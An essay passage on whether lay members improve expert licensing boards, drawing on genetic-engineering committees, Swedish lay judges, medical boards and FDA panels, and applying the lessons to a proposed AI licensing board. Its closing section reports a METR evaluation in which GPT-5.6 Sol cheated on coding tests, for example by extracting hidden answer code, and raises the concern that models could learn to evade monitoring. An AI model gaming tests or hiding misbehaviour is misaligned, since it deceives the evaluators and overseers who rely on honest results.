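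In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered NIH to add non-scientists to the RAC. The new rule reserved at least a fifth of the seats for people with knowledge of law, public attitudes, public or occupational health, professional conduct or related fields. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that lay people wouldn't understand the science. One of the non-scientists, Ray Thornton, later chaired the committee.

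These RAC members were not representatives in the British sense, because someone who sits on a committee for her knowledge of public health law has no group to instruct or replace her. The RAC is therefore a better test of mixing scientists with outsiders than of giving affected groups votes. Canada went further with this mixing. Its committee had five lay members and four scientists, only one of whom used the new techniques.

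The American newcomers' achievements are also harder to judge. The committee met in public, so anyone could hear the arguments, but NIH soon relaxed its controls with the new members in place. This suggests that they didn't obstruct research, as some had feared, but they may also have had little influence. The relaxation seems to have been reasonable, since laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

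The RAC outlasted the original fear by taking on experiments that put DNA into human patients. It began preparing to review them in 1983 and reviewed its first in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 1996 NIH proposed replacing the 25 members with a committee of six to ten, then revised the plan after receiving 71 written comments. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* later described the committee as serving "the scientific and lay publics".

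### Who chooses the representatives

A government that picks a group's representative can pick someone who won't cause trouble. The education department invited GMAG's four public interest members without publishing any criteria. One was Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science at Leeds University who was active on the committee and often critical of policy. After two years the department wrote asking him to stand down, for the sake of "balance and continuity". Two of the other three wanted to leave anyway, so removing Ravetz reduced continuity by leaving only one of the original four.

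Letting groups choose their own representatives helps only if it is clear who belongs to the group. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, recommended the union members. The Association of University Teachers also wanted a seat but couldn't get the TUC's backing, although universities did much of the research. Workers at least have unions that can recommend someone, while most consumers and people worried about privacy belong to no organisation that could claim to speak for them.

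Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would choose the public interest organisations. A group that wants safer AI products and a group that wants developers to stop building frontier models would send very different people. Politicians would have chosen the worker and civil society members of California's draft commission. Britain tried open applications for a commission on agricultural biotechnology. The Independent reported that the government would advertise the 15 seats in national newspapers and encourage lay people, consumer representatives and environmentalists to apply. Open applications widen the field of candidates, but someone still has to choose among them. Published criteria and a fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would at least have protected Ravetz.

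### Bargaining and weighing evidence

Critics also worry that representatives will trade favours instead of weighing evidence. Suppose each group on GMAG had voted as a bloc, with everyone present. The eight scientists would have needed only one of the other three groups for a majority of ten out of 19. The unions, the public interest members and management could have outvoted the scientists only by voting together. The two managers would therefore have had as much bargaining power as the four trade unionists, and the chairman's vote would never have mattered. A union that wanted stricter containment might have had to offer management a concession in return, perhaps on secrecy.

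GMAG did more than broker deals between interests. In November 1978 it published a new method for setting containment, based on an idea of the biologist Sydney Brenner, that would start by quantifying the risks of each experiment where possible. A committee interested only in deals would have had little use for this. The secrecy procedure was clearly a compromise between interests, but that was a sensible way to decide how much commercial secrecy to allow, since the question has no technically correct answer.

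The objection is stronger for factual questions. If a representative's group has already told her how to vote on whether a model can help build a weapon, her vote adds no information, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to count it. A board could reduce this problem by leaving such questions to its evaluators and having representatives vote on the conditions of a licence.

### Groups without a seat

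Seats for affected groups favour people who are already organised, a complaint Fiorino made about American risk policy. GMAG decided early not to consider the social consequences of genetic engineering. When Mark Richmond, a bacteriologist on the committee, told MPs this in 1978, *New Scientist* reported that the MPs were "visibly shaken". Huzair attributes GMAG's narrow focus on laboratory safety partly to the central role of the unions, whose members worked in the laboratories, and partly to a closed debate. The committee that replaced GMAG in 1984 kept seats for employers and employees but had none for public interest groups.

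The unions had a reasonable answer while the danger was infection, because measures that protect laboratory workers also protect everyone they meet. In 1973 a London laboratory technician caught smallpox, and two visitors to her hospital ward caught it and died. In AI, workers' interests may not match the public's so well. A developer's employees could be the first to notice rushed safety tests, but many own shares that would rise in value after a successful release. A board with worker seats would therefore still need members with no stake in the outcome.

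People abroad are harder to include. The seats that Nguyen and colleagues propose would go to allied governments, so a Nigerian exposed to the same engineered pathogen as a Belgian would have no representative on the board. Allied governments also have commercial interests. A French representative, for example, might find it hard to ignore how a decision would affect the French AI company Mistral.

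A rule can protect some of these people without giving them a seat. GMAG wanted anyone sending genetically manipulated material abroad to ask for assurances that recipients would adopt safeguards like the British or American ones. An AI law could likewise require the board to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when estimating the harm from a model.

People not yet born can't choose, instruct or dismiss a representative. The government would have to pick someone to fill their seat, and that person would have to work out what future people would want, which is very close to what a lay member already does. The HFEA had no seat for future generations when it approved mitochondrial donation, although the decision affected them. Instead of creating such a seat, a legislature could require every member to consider future people, and require the board to explain in each licence how it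 had done so.

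## Whether lay members change decisions

A lay member can change a decision by casting the vote that tips it, or by saying something that leads the experts to vote differently or add a condition. Most of the evidence is about votes, because they are easy to count. It comes from courts, medical boards and drug committees, since no board yet licenses frontier AI models.

### How often two votes out of seven matter

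Take a board of seven that grants a licence if at least four members vote for it. Two members are lay and always vote the same way. Each of the five experts votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. If four or five experts vote yes, the developer gets its licence whatever the lay pair does. If one expert or none votes yes, the pair can't rescue the application. So the pair decides the result when exactly two or three experts vote yes, which has the probability

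$$\binom{5}{2}p^{2}(1-p)^{3}+\binom{5}{3}p^{3}(1-p)^{2}=10\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

This comes to 62.5% when each expert is as likely to vote yes as no, and falls to about 8% when each votes yes nine times in ten. The same method works for other numbers of lay members.

| Lay members voting together, out of seven | Experts each vote yes 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
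| 2 | 62.5% | 44.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75.2% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Four lay members who vote together always decide, because three experts can neither reach four votes nor stop the others from reaching them.

The lay pair can decide the result without overruling the experts, since it may side with most of them. If each expert votes yes 90% of the time and the lay pair always votes no, the pair defeats an expert majority in about 7% of cases, those in which exactly three experts vote yes.

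The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Suppose the law required five votes out of seven to grant a licence. The two lay members' votes would decide the outcome whenever three or four of the five experts voted yes. If each expert independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, this would happen in about 40% of cases. A legislature that wants lay members to restrain licensing could achieve more by raising the threshold by one vote than by adding a third lay member.

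The least realistic assumption is that the experts vote independently. The lay pair never decides the outcome if all five experts share one opinion, but decides it every time if they split into fixed camps of three and two. Such a split is quite possible on an AI board because AI researchers disagree sharply about the dangers of their field.

An average approval rate also hides the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the experts unanimously approve four applications in five, and on the fifth each expert is independently as likely to vote yes as no. They still vote yes 90% of the time, but the lay pair now decides 12.5% of applications instead of 8%, all of them from the contested fifth.

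The model also treats every application as a yes-or-no choice and includes no discussion before the vote. It can't show whether the lay pair was right. Answering that requires evidence from real boards, few of which have kept useful records.

### Lay judges in Gothenburg

Sweden's district courts come closest to an experiment. When a defendant could go to prison, one professional judge sits with three lay judges, and all four votes count equally. The lay judges volunteer, political parties nominate them, and the local council appoints them for four years. In Gothenburg, coordinators assign the lay judges' dates long before anyone knows which cases the court will hear, and the lay judges learn their case when they arrive. The coordinators try to choose people with some experience for murder and rape cases, but otherwise defendants get lay judges more or less by chance.

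*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) used this lottery to study 956 cases from 2009 to 2012, mostly involving violence or threats. If one of the three lay judges came from the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, defendants with Arabic-sounding names were 17 percentage points more likely to be convicted. If one came from the Left Party, which describes itself as feminist, convictions rose by 14 percentage points in cases with a female victim.

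Because assignment was close to random, these effects come from the lay judges rather than the cases they heard. The first estimate rests on few people, though. The data include 255 defendants with Arabic-sounding names, and 9% of all defendants faced a Sweden Democrat, so we would expect only about 23 of those 255 to have faced one by chance.

This is the best causal evidence that the choice of lay members can change decisions, but it is uncomfortable for their supporters, because a defendant's chance of conviction shouldn't depend on his name and the politics of whichever members were available. The Left Party's effect is harder to judge. Nobody knows which of the verdicts were right, and the party's members may have been correcting other judges who took violence against women too lightly.

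Every panel in the study had three lay judges, so the study compares lay judges with one another. It can't show whether professional judges sitting alone would have convicted more or fewer people. For an AI board with a lay majority, the study is mainly relevant to how lay members are appointed. If political parties nominated them, one panel might license a developer that another would refuse on the same evidence.

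Open disagreement was rare in Gothenburg. The professional judge dissented from the verdict or sentence in about 3% of observations, and at least one lay judge did so in about 5%. Three lay judges who agree can always outvote the professional, so they had far more power than they used. The court's records don't show whether the evidence was usually clear or the lay judges gave way to the professional.

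Anwar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of votes from the effect of persuasion by simulating verdicts in a court where nobody influenced anybody else. The real court reached unanimous verdicts substantially more often than the simulated one. They infer that some lay judges who would have been outvoted anyway changed their votes to avoid a recorded split.

Left Party and Sweden Democrat members affected verdicts mostly through their own votes. Left Party members also changed some verdicts by persuading centrist colleagues, which Sweden Democrats hardly ever did. Less experienced centrists were easier to persuade.

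### Public members of American medical boards

American state medical boards license doctors and punish them for misconduct. Practitioners hold most of the seats, and public members hold about 24%, according to *Organizational Professionalism*. If doctors protect one another, boards with more public members should punish doctors more often.

Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested the effect of lay members on 65 boards, using data for 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. They compared each board with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as a stricter medical culture. The share of non-physicians had no statistically significant effect on the total number of disciplinary actions, or on licences removed, licences restricted or milder penalties when each was analysed separately.

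Other changes did affect how often boards disciplined doctors. When a board gained full power to discipline doctors without consulting the rest of the state government, it took 1.66 more actions a year per 1,000 doctors, an increase of 23.5% relative to the average. Boards with more members or more staff per doctor also disciplined doctors more often.

Law and Hansen interpret their results as causal, partly because earlier changes in discipline didn't predict later changes in membership. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, since legislatures chose when to add public members and may have had reasons the data don't capture.

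The lack of an effect is also weaker evidence against lay members than it seems, because the boards had so few of them. No board in the sample had a lay majority, and on most boards lay members held between 10% and 30% of the seats. Virginia made one of the larger changes in 2001, going from two public members out of 17 to four out of 18, according to *Public Members*, an article about these boards. Suppose each of the other 14 members votes to clear an accused doctor 90% of the time. Under simple majority voting, the four public members would decide fewer than 1% of cases even if they always voted together.

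Law and Hansen understood that the boards usually needed near unanimity, and thought this could give outsiders real influence. But if nearly everyone must agree to punish a doctor, a few public members can block a penalty and can't impose one. The rule would help them if they were more lenient than the doctors, but they weren't appointed to be lenient. On an AI board, requiring near unanimity to grant a licence would help cautious members, while requiring it to revoke one would help the developer.

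An earlier study by Dolan and Urban (1983), which Law and Hansen discuss, found the opposite. In data from 1960 to 1977, boards with more non-physicians disciplined doctors more often. But the study did not compare each board with itself over time. Law and Hansen found a similar association for the mildest penalties, and it disappeared when they made that comparison. This suggests that stricter states also appointed more non-physicians.

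But the two periods were very different. In the mid-1960s boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year, so public members had a lot of inaction to object to. By the 1990s lawsuits, consumer groups and the press had already pushed the boards to act, which may have left less for public members to add. If so, public members are most useful on boards that face no other outside scrutiny.

The number of penalties is also a crude measure of how good a board's decisions are. If a public member persuaded the board to punish a dangerous surgeon instead of a harmless one with untidy records, its decisions would improve but the count would stay the same. The data show that adding a few citizens didn't make boards noticeably tougher on doctors. They can't support the claim in *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), a study of legal and medical boards in three states, that appointing citizens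 might improve public acceptance but is a "cosmetic change".

### Consumer and patient votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists for advice on difficult drug applications. A typical committee includes one consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and one patient representative, who has the disease in question or cares for someone who does. Between 2017 and 2021 the median committee had 15 members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The agency later acted in line with the committee's recommendation in 75 of 88 cases, so a vote that changed a recommendation would often have changed the agency's action too.

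The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) has the most detailed count, covering 5,719 votes on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012. Among members with no financial conflict, experts voted to approve 62.6% of the time, consumer representatives 55.9% and patient representatives 68.2%. After adjusting for the drug and members' other characteristics, the institute found that the odds of a yes vote were 22% lower for consumer representatives than for experts, and 34% higher for patient representatives.

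The institute focused mainly on experts' financial conflicts of interest and concluded that they had little effect on votes. Its overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, who had an obvious stake in that conclusion but not in how consumer representatives compare with patients.

These figures show that the two kinds of lay member judged drugs differently from the experts, and in opposite directions. A patient with no good treatment may accept a risk that a healthy consumer wouldn't. When two lay members vote in opposite directions, their votes cancel out and the majority of the experts decides, as it would without them. The voting arithmetic above assumed that the two lay members always agree, so it overstates their influence on a board that reserves one seat for people who might benefit from a model and another for people it might harm.

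The institute also removed the votes of members with financial conflicts, 11.6% of the total, and recounted. Only five recommendations changed, and four of those changes began or ended in a tie. Consumer and patient representatives made up about 11% of the sample. Removing their votes would not change the same five recommendations, but the recount gives a rough idea of how rarely so small a share of the votes changes a committee's recommendation.

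Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so a representative could decide a close vote. Their own study of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 shows that representatives' votes may not be independent of industry. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation partly funded by drug companies. At 10.7%, the money came from the company whose drug the committee was discussing. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't measure whether these ties affected anyone's vote. In the Searle data, patient representatives with a financial conflict of their own voted for approval 85.7% of the time, but there were few such representatives.

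All this evidence is correlational, so it can't show how a committee would have voted with two more cardiologists in place of the representatives. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, states that it didn't account for how non-expert voters affected recommendations.

### Why lay members go along with experts

People defer to those who seem to know more. A lay member who can't follow an argument about how a model behaves under testing has good reason to trust someone who can. But it becomes a problem when she also defers on how much risk is acceptable, because nobody has told her that this isn't a technical question.

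Experts defer too. Until 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud in turn, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the end of this practice to estimate how often members followed earlier votes. They concluded that about half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of votes under the old system were cast for that reason. If specialists do this among themselves, a consumer representative sitting with 13 of them is probably under more pressure to defer.

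According to *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, members of the German committee that advises on which medicines pharmacies may sell without a prescription wanted to hear from patients or consumers, but thought the scientific discussions would be too difficult for a representative. Yet one voting member admitted having "no idea what to vote for" when the committee turned to medicines for snakes and fish, and suspected that the vets were in the same position with human medicines. On an AI board, a machine-learning researcher voting on a biological risk might understand it no better than a lay member such as a judge, and might be less likely to admit it.

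#### Speaking and voting order

After mid-2007, FDA members voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, before and after the change. The share of questions decided unanimously fell from about 45% to 26%. Discussions also covered more topics, members put more of their questions to one another, and talking time became more equal. The wider discussion explained most of the fall in unanimity. Members could no longer wait to see how a respected colleague voted, so they apparently had to find out beforehand what that colleague thought and why.

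The drugs that committees recommended under the new system were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The voting rule may not fully explain the improvement, because a law of the same year restricted financial conflicts and sent more new drugs to committees. In the Searle Civil Justice Institute's data, the share of meetings with at least one conflicted member fell from between 70% and 90% to 29% in 2008. The study has no findings specific to lay members, but its results suggest that a simple change in procedure can help a committee make better use of its existing members.

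A smaller study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, looked at split votes on an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to vote in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One explanation is that the early speakers had already persuaded the others. But if late voters follow the crowd, they should have been in the majority more often. Perhaps some late speakers give in while the rest raise objections after their colleagues have stopped listening.

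A board could ask its lay members to speak before any expert has given an opinion. They would then speak without the experts' explanations, so this would work best after a separate session in which the experts only answered questions.

#### Papers, questions and agendas

Whoever writes the papers decides which options the members see. Suppose all seven members of an AI board would rather approve a model's release than refuse it, but five would prefer to limit it to vetted laboratories for the first six months. If the staff's paper asks only whether to approve or refuse, all seven vote to approve. The five get a result they like less than the limited release, which they had the votes to pass, and the record shows no disagreement.

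Experts are given the same question on the same paper, but they are better able to notice what is missing. Someone who has run safety tests knows that a staged release is possible and what it would cost. A lay member may assume the staff have already considered every reasonable option. The study of FDA votes from 2010 to 2021 found that the wording of questions varied substantially even when the agency was asking about the same thing, and suggested that the wording could influence how advisers voted.

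Even with four of seven votes, lay members can only choose among the options they know about. To widen those options, they would need the right to ask for another test or draft condition before the staff finish their paper, and enough time to use that right.

#### Being the only one

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most research on human subjects before it begins. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member from outside science and at least one with no tie to the institution, but one person can meet both requirements.

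*Institutional Review Board Assessment* warns that an attendance list doesn't show that the required perspectives were heard. A few members frequently dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. The paper suggests that boards check minutes or recordings for voices that are systematically missing, and regularly ask members whether they feel heard.

A lone lay member has no peer to compare notes with or to back her up when she has to ask repeatedly what a term means. Adding a second lay member does not solve this problem, particularly if the two disagree, but each can at least find out whether the other was also confused.

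Lay seats are hard to keep filled. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of 84 committee chairs, reports that committees have trouble keeping members, especially community representatives. The Badger Institute, a think tank that favours less licensing, reports in *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* that the state's occupational licensing boards have routinely broken the law that requires public members.

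One solution is to appoint an outsider who isn't intimidated by scientists, but that person may be an expert too. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a Louisiana hospital's review board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist and 25 years as a scientific member of such boards. He wanted to represent patients' safety and interests, and he could surely challenge a researcher's methods, but he isn't a lay member in any useful sense. A board of people like him would show only that independent experts speak up, which few people doubt.

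### Influence that leaves no trace in the votes

A lay member can change the conditions of a licence without changing how anyone votes. Suppose an AI board is about to let 200 vetted laboratories use a model's biological abilities. A lay member, who is a judge, asks what happens if someone steals a laboratory's password. Nobody has a good answer, so the board adds a condition that laboratories must report a stolen account within a day and that the developer must be able to shut it off. The vote is seven to none, as it would have been without the question, so a researcher who only counted votes would conclude that the judge had no effect.

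What lay members say in discussion may matter more than how they vote. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that the main impact of each committee member is "his or her contribution to the discussion". The Gothenburg simulation offers some support, since Left Party lay judges persuaded colleagues and so changed verdicts. But those colleagues were also lay judges, and it is easier to persuade another amateur about a fight outside a bar than to persuade five machine-learning researchers about a test result.

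Experts may also change their behaviour before a lay member says anything. A scientist who knows that a nurse will be in the room may try to write a plain explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable and find that he doesn't have one. A developer that expects to be asked about stolen passwords may fix the problem before applying for a licence. If this worked perfectly, the lay member would never need to object and would appear to have no effect.

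Supporters of lay members should use this argument carefully, because it lets them count every meeting where lay members say nothing as evidence for their side. A lay member who has prevented bad applications leaves the same voting record as one who has had no effect. Telling them apart would require comparing applications, draft conditions and staff papers from before and after the lay members joined. Even then, other changes at the same time could obscure the lay members' effect, as they did at the FDA in 2007.

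An AI authority that decided cases in small panels could run a better test by randomly assigning some applications to panels with two lay members and others to all-expert panels of the same size. It could record the proposed conditions at every stage, then have assessors who didn't know which kind of panel had handled a case judge how well the final conditions covered the real dangers. To measure whether developers act differently when they expect lay members, the authority would have to tell some of them in advance which kind of panel they would face. Frontier developers release too few models for quick results, so the authority might have to begin with smaller decisions, such as which laboratories may use a restricted model.

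## Whether non-specialists can judge the technical evidence

A lay member who has a vote, the papers and a chance to speak may still be unable to tell good evidence from bad. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to judge a scientific dispute that had Nobel prizewinners on both sides. The board's work is some of the best evidence on how well people without specialist training can judge technical questions.

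### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and the city council halted the research while a citizens' board studied the danger. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already taken a side.

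Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the people he picked. The chairman was the city's health commissioner, who later gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four men and four women:

- a former mayor who ran a business
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
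- a structural engineer
- a public health nurse
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University

None of them did biological research, though the doctor and the nurse knew more about infection than most residents.

The board had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and it could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval. The members met twice a week for about four months, according to Cambridge Day (2026). *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony, from senior federal officials as well as laboratory technicians. They ran the hearings like a trial in which scientists had to prove the research safe "beyond all reasonable doubt",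 according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. The council adopted these conditions by nine votes to none in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Scientists working at P3 had to use weakened bacteria, known as EK2, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. They had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any living in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a community representative with no tie to the institution, and a new city committee would review every proposal. The ordinance banned any experiment too dangerous for P3 and EK2 together.

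The board also recommended a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could look for illnesses that took years to appear. The federal guidelines dealt mainly with short-term dangers.

### Later verdicts on the board

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. But Meselson thought the EK2 rule was too strict, because the board's conditions for P3 would have been safe enough for experiments at P4, the highest level. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, replied that the federal government might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

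Hayes said this safeguard came from a University of Michigan study. The residents had compared what specialists elsewhere proposed and picked a stricter option, which is a realistic way for lay people to set a technical condition.

Krimsky thought the board had shown that citizens could grasp a complex technical debate. He recalled that members noticed how often scientists' assurances rested on analogies or a narrow set of data. Some also doubted that tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. Neither doubt requires experience of splicing DNA. Krimsky was hardly neutral, though, and *A Controversy On Tape* reports that reviewers of his later book on the controversy accused him of bias. Park and Thacher also admired the board, but they were writing in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing group that had campaigned for public control of the research.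 Time wrote that the citizens had "mastered the complex issues", and used this to argue against stricter laws. No one seems to have given the same evidence to a board of biologists to see whether it would have decided differently.

The decision to let the research proceed looks right in hindsight, because no known public health crisis has followed from recombinant DNA research. The extra conditions now look more cautious than necessary, and the MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the city forbade work that federal rules allowed. Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 experiments, because the federal government had relaxed its guidelines by the time the building was finished.

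A later episode is better evidence that residents could contribute something substantive. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge, and the city reconvened the board. Its inquiry found that many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes that were more than 100 years old and notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would be connected to them. A molecular biologist, though far better informed than the residents about genetically engineered bacteria, could probably have said nothing about the pipes. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers. In June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but the incident showed that they could leave the building through the drains.

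### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

The best-known study of this kind of local knowledge is *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there and expected the restrictions to last three weeks. Its scientists assumed that the soil would soon bind the caesium, as clay soils do. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile and plants kept absorbing it. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

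Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that officials had ignored things the farmers knew. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with a mineral called bentonite to test whether it would reduce the caesium the sheep took in. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

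The study shows that outsiders can spot mistakes made by official experts. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Wynne chose a case in which the scientists had gone badly wrong, and other local objections may have been mistaken. The farmers' correct objections were about sheep, not the chemistry of caesium in peat, where the scientists made the error that did most to prolong the ban. The farmers also knew from experience how hill sheep behave in pens, which a randomly chosen Londoner in a lay seat would not have known.

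### Doing a science and discussing it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, made a similar criticism of the phrase "lay expertise" in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that the farmers were experts without certificates. "Contributory expertise" is their term for the ability to do the work of a field, which the farmers had in hill farming. "Interactional expertise" is the ability to discuss a field competently with the people who work in it, without being able to do the work.

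Collins tried to show that interactional expertise exists by taking a test. He had spent about 30 years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he had never done their research. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered the same seven questions, and nine other specialists read the answers. Seven of the nine couldn't tell which answers came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

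This is encouraging for lay members, but Collins took decades to reach that standard, and nobody can reach it through 75 hours of testimony. The Cambridge residents instead decided which experts to believe without mastering their subject, a more modest skill that Collins and Evans also discuss. A listener can notice whether an expert contradicts himself, avoids a question, or has money or a career at stake. Park and Thacher pointed out that senior politicians already choose between experts in this way. They also thought the board depended on having scientists nearby who disagreed with Harvard and were willing to testify. Comparing experts won't reveal a mistake they all make. Confidence can also mislead listeners. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had "the more polished argument", although the data also supported them.

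Replying to Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), Wynne objected that they took the question for granted and asked only who was competent to answer it. In the same year Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* that institutions help decide who counts as an expert, so nobody can separate experts from non-experts before the politics begins.

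These critics are right about how a question gets chosen. Machine-learning researchers are the experts on how long a task a model can complete, but mostly not on whether hospitals could cope with the attacks that the model makes possible. But once an AI board has settled on a factual question, some people are much better at answering it than others, and a lay member has to work out whose answer to trust.

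### Reading an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI board would have to read documents like the one that METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published in June about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It isn't how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

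The model often cheated, so the result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in three, failing in three and cheating in four. The second column below gives its success rate under each scoring rule, and the other columns give METR's actual results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

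| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. The tasks in the example are longer than the horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and well below it under the third. METR normally uses the first rule, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

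A trained lay member could challenge much of this evidence. She could see that the middle estimate is nearly useless, since its interval runs from less than two days of a person's working time to more than five years. She could also doubt the highest figure, because a test whose longest tasks take about a day can't directly measure performance on tasks that take 270 hours.

A lay member could ask whether METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a licensing decision. The rule makes sense if the board wants to know whether the model can do engineering work without cheating. But if the board is worried about hacking, a model that extracts hidden code from its own test has shown a relevant skill. Counting the attempt as a success would overstate the model's other abilities, though, because most real tasks have no hidden answer to find.

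METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A judge would probably ask whether anyone independent had checked those scores. She might also ask about METR's agreement with OpenAI, which gave the company's communications and legal staff the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

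METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cases where the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. Yet METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A lay member with no technical training could ask what result would have counted against OpenAI's monitoring. One sensible answer would be outside testers finding serious misconduct that the company had missed, but the board should hear an answer before it relies on METR's argument.

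Other questions need a specialist, such as whether METR missed some of the cheating or mistook a legitimate shortcut for a forbidden one. Judging that requires the ability to read the model's code and the records of its attempts. METR also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lay member could ask METR to repeat the test with different wording, but she couldn't design the new test or tell whether it was fair.

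A lay member may also not know there is anything to ask about. METR disclosed all three figures and explained the problem. If a board's papers had given only the first, 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and few lay members would have thought to ask about cheating.

### Learning in time

The Cambridge board took more than four months to report, whereas Hassabis's plan allows at most 30 days. Hearing 75 hours of testimony in 30 days would take about three and a half hours every working day, not counting time to read documents.

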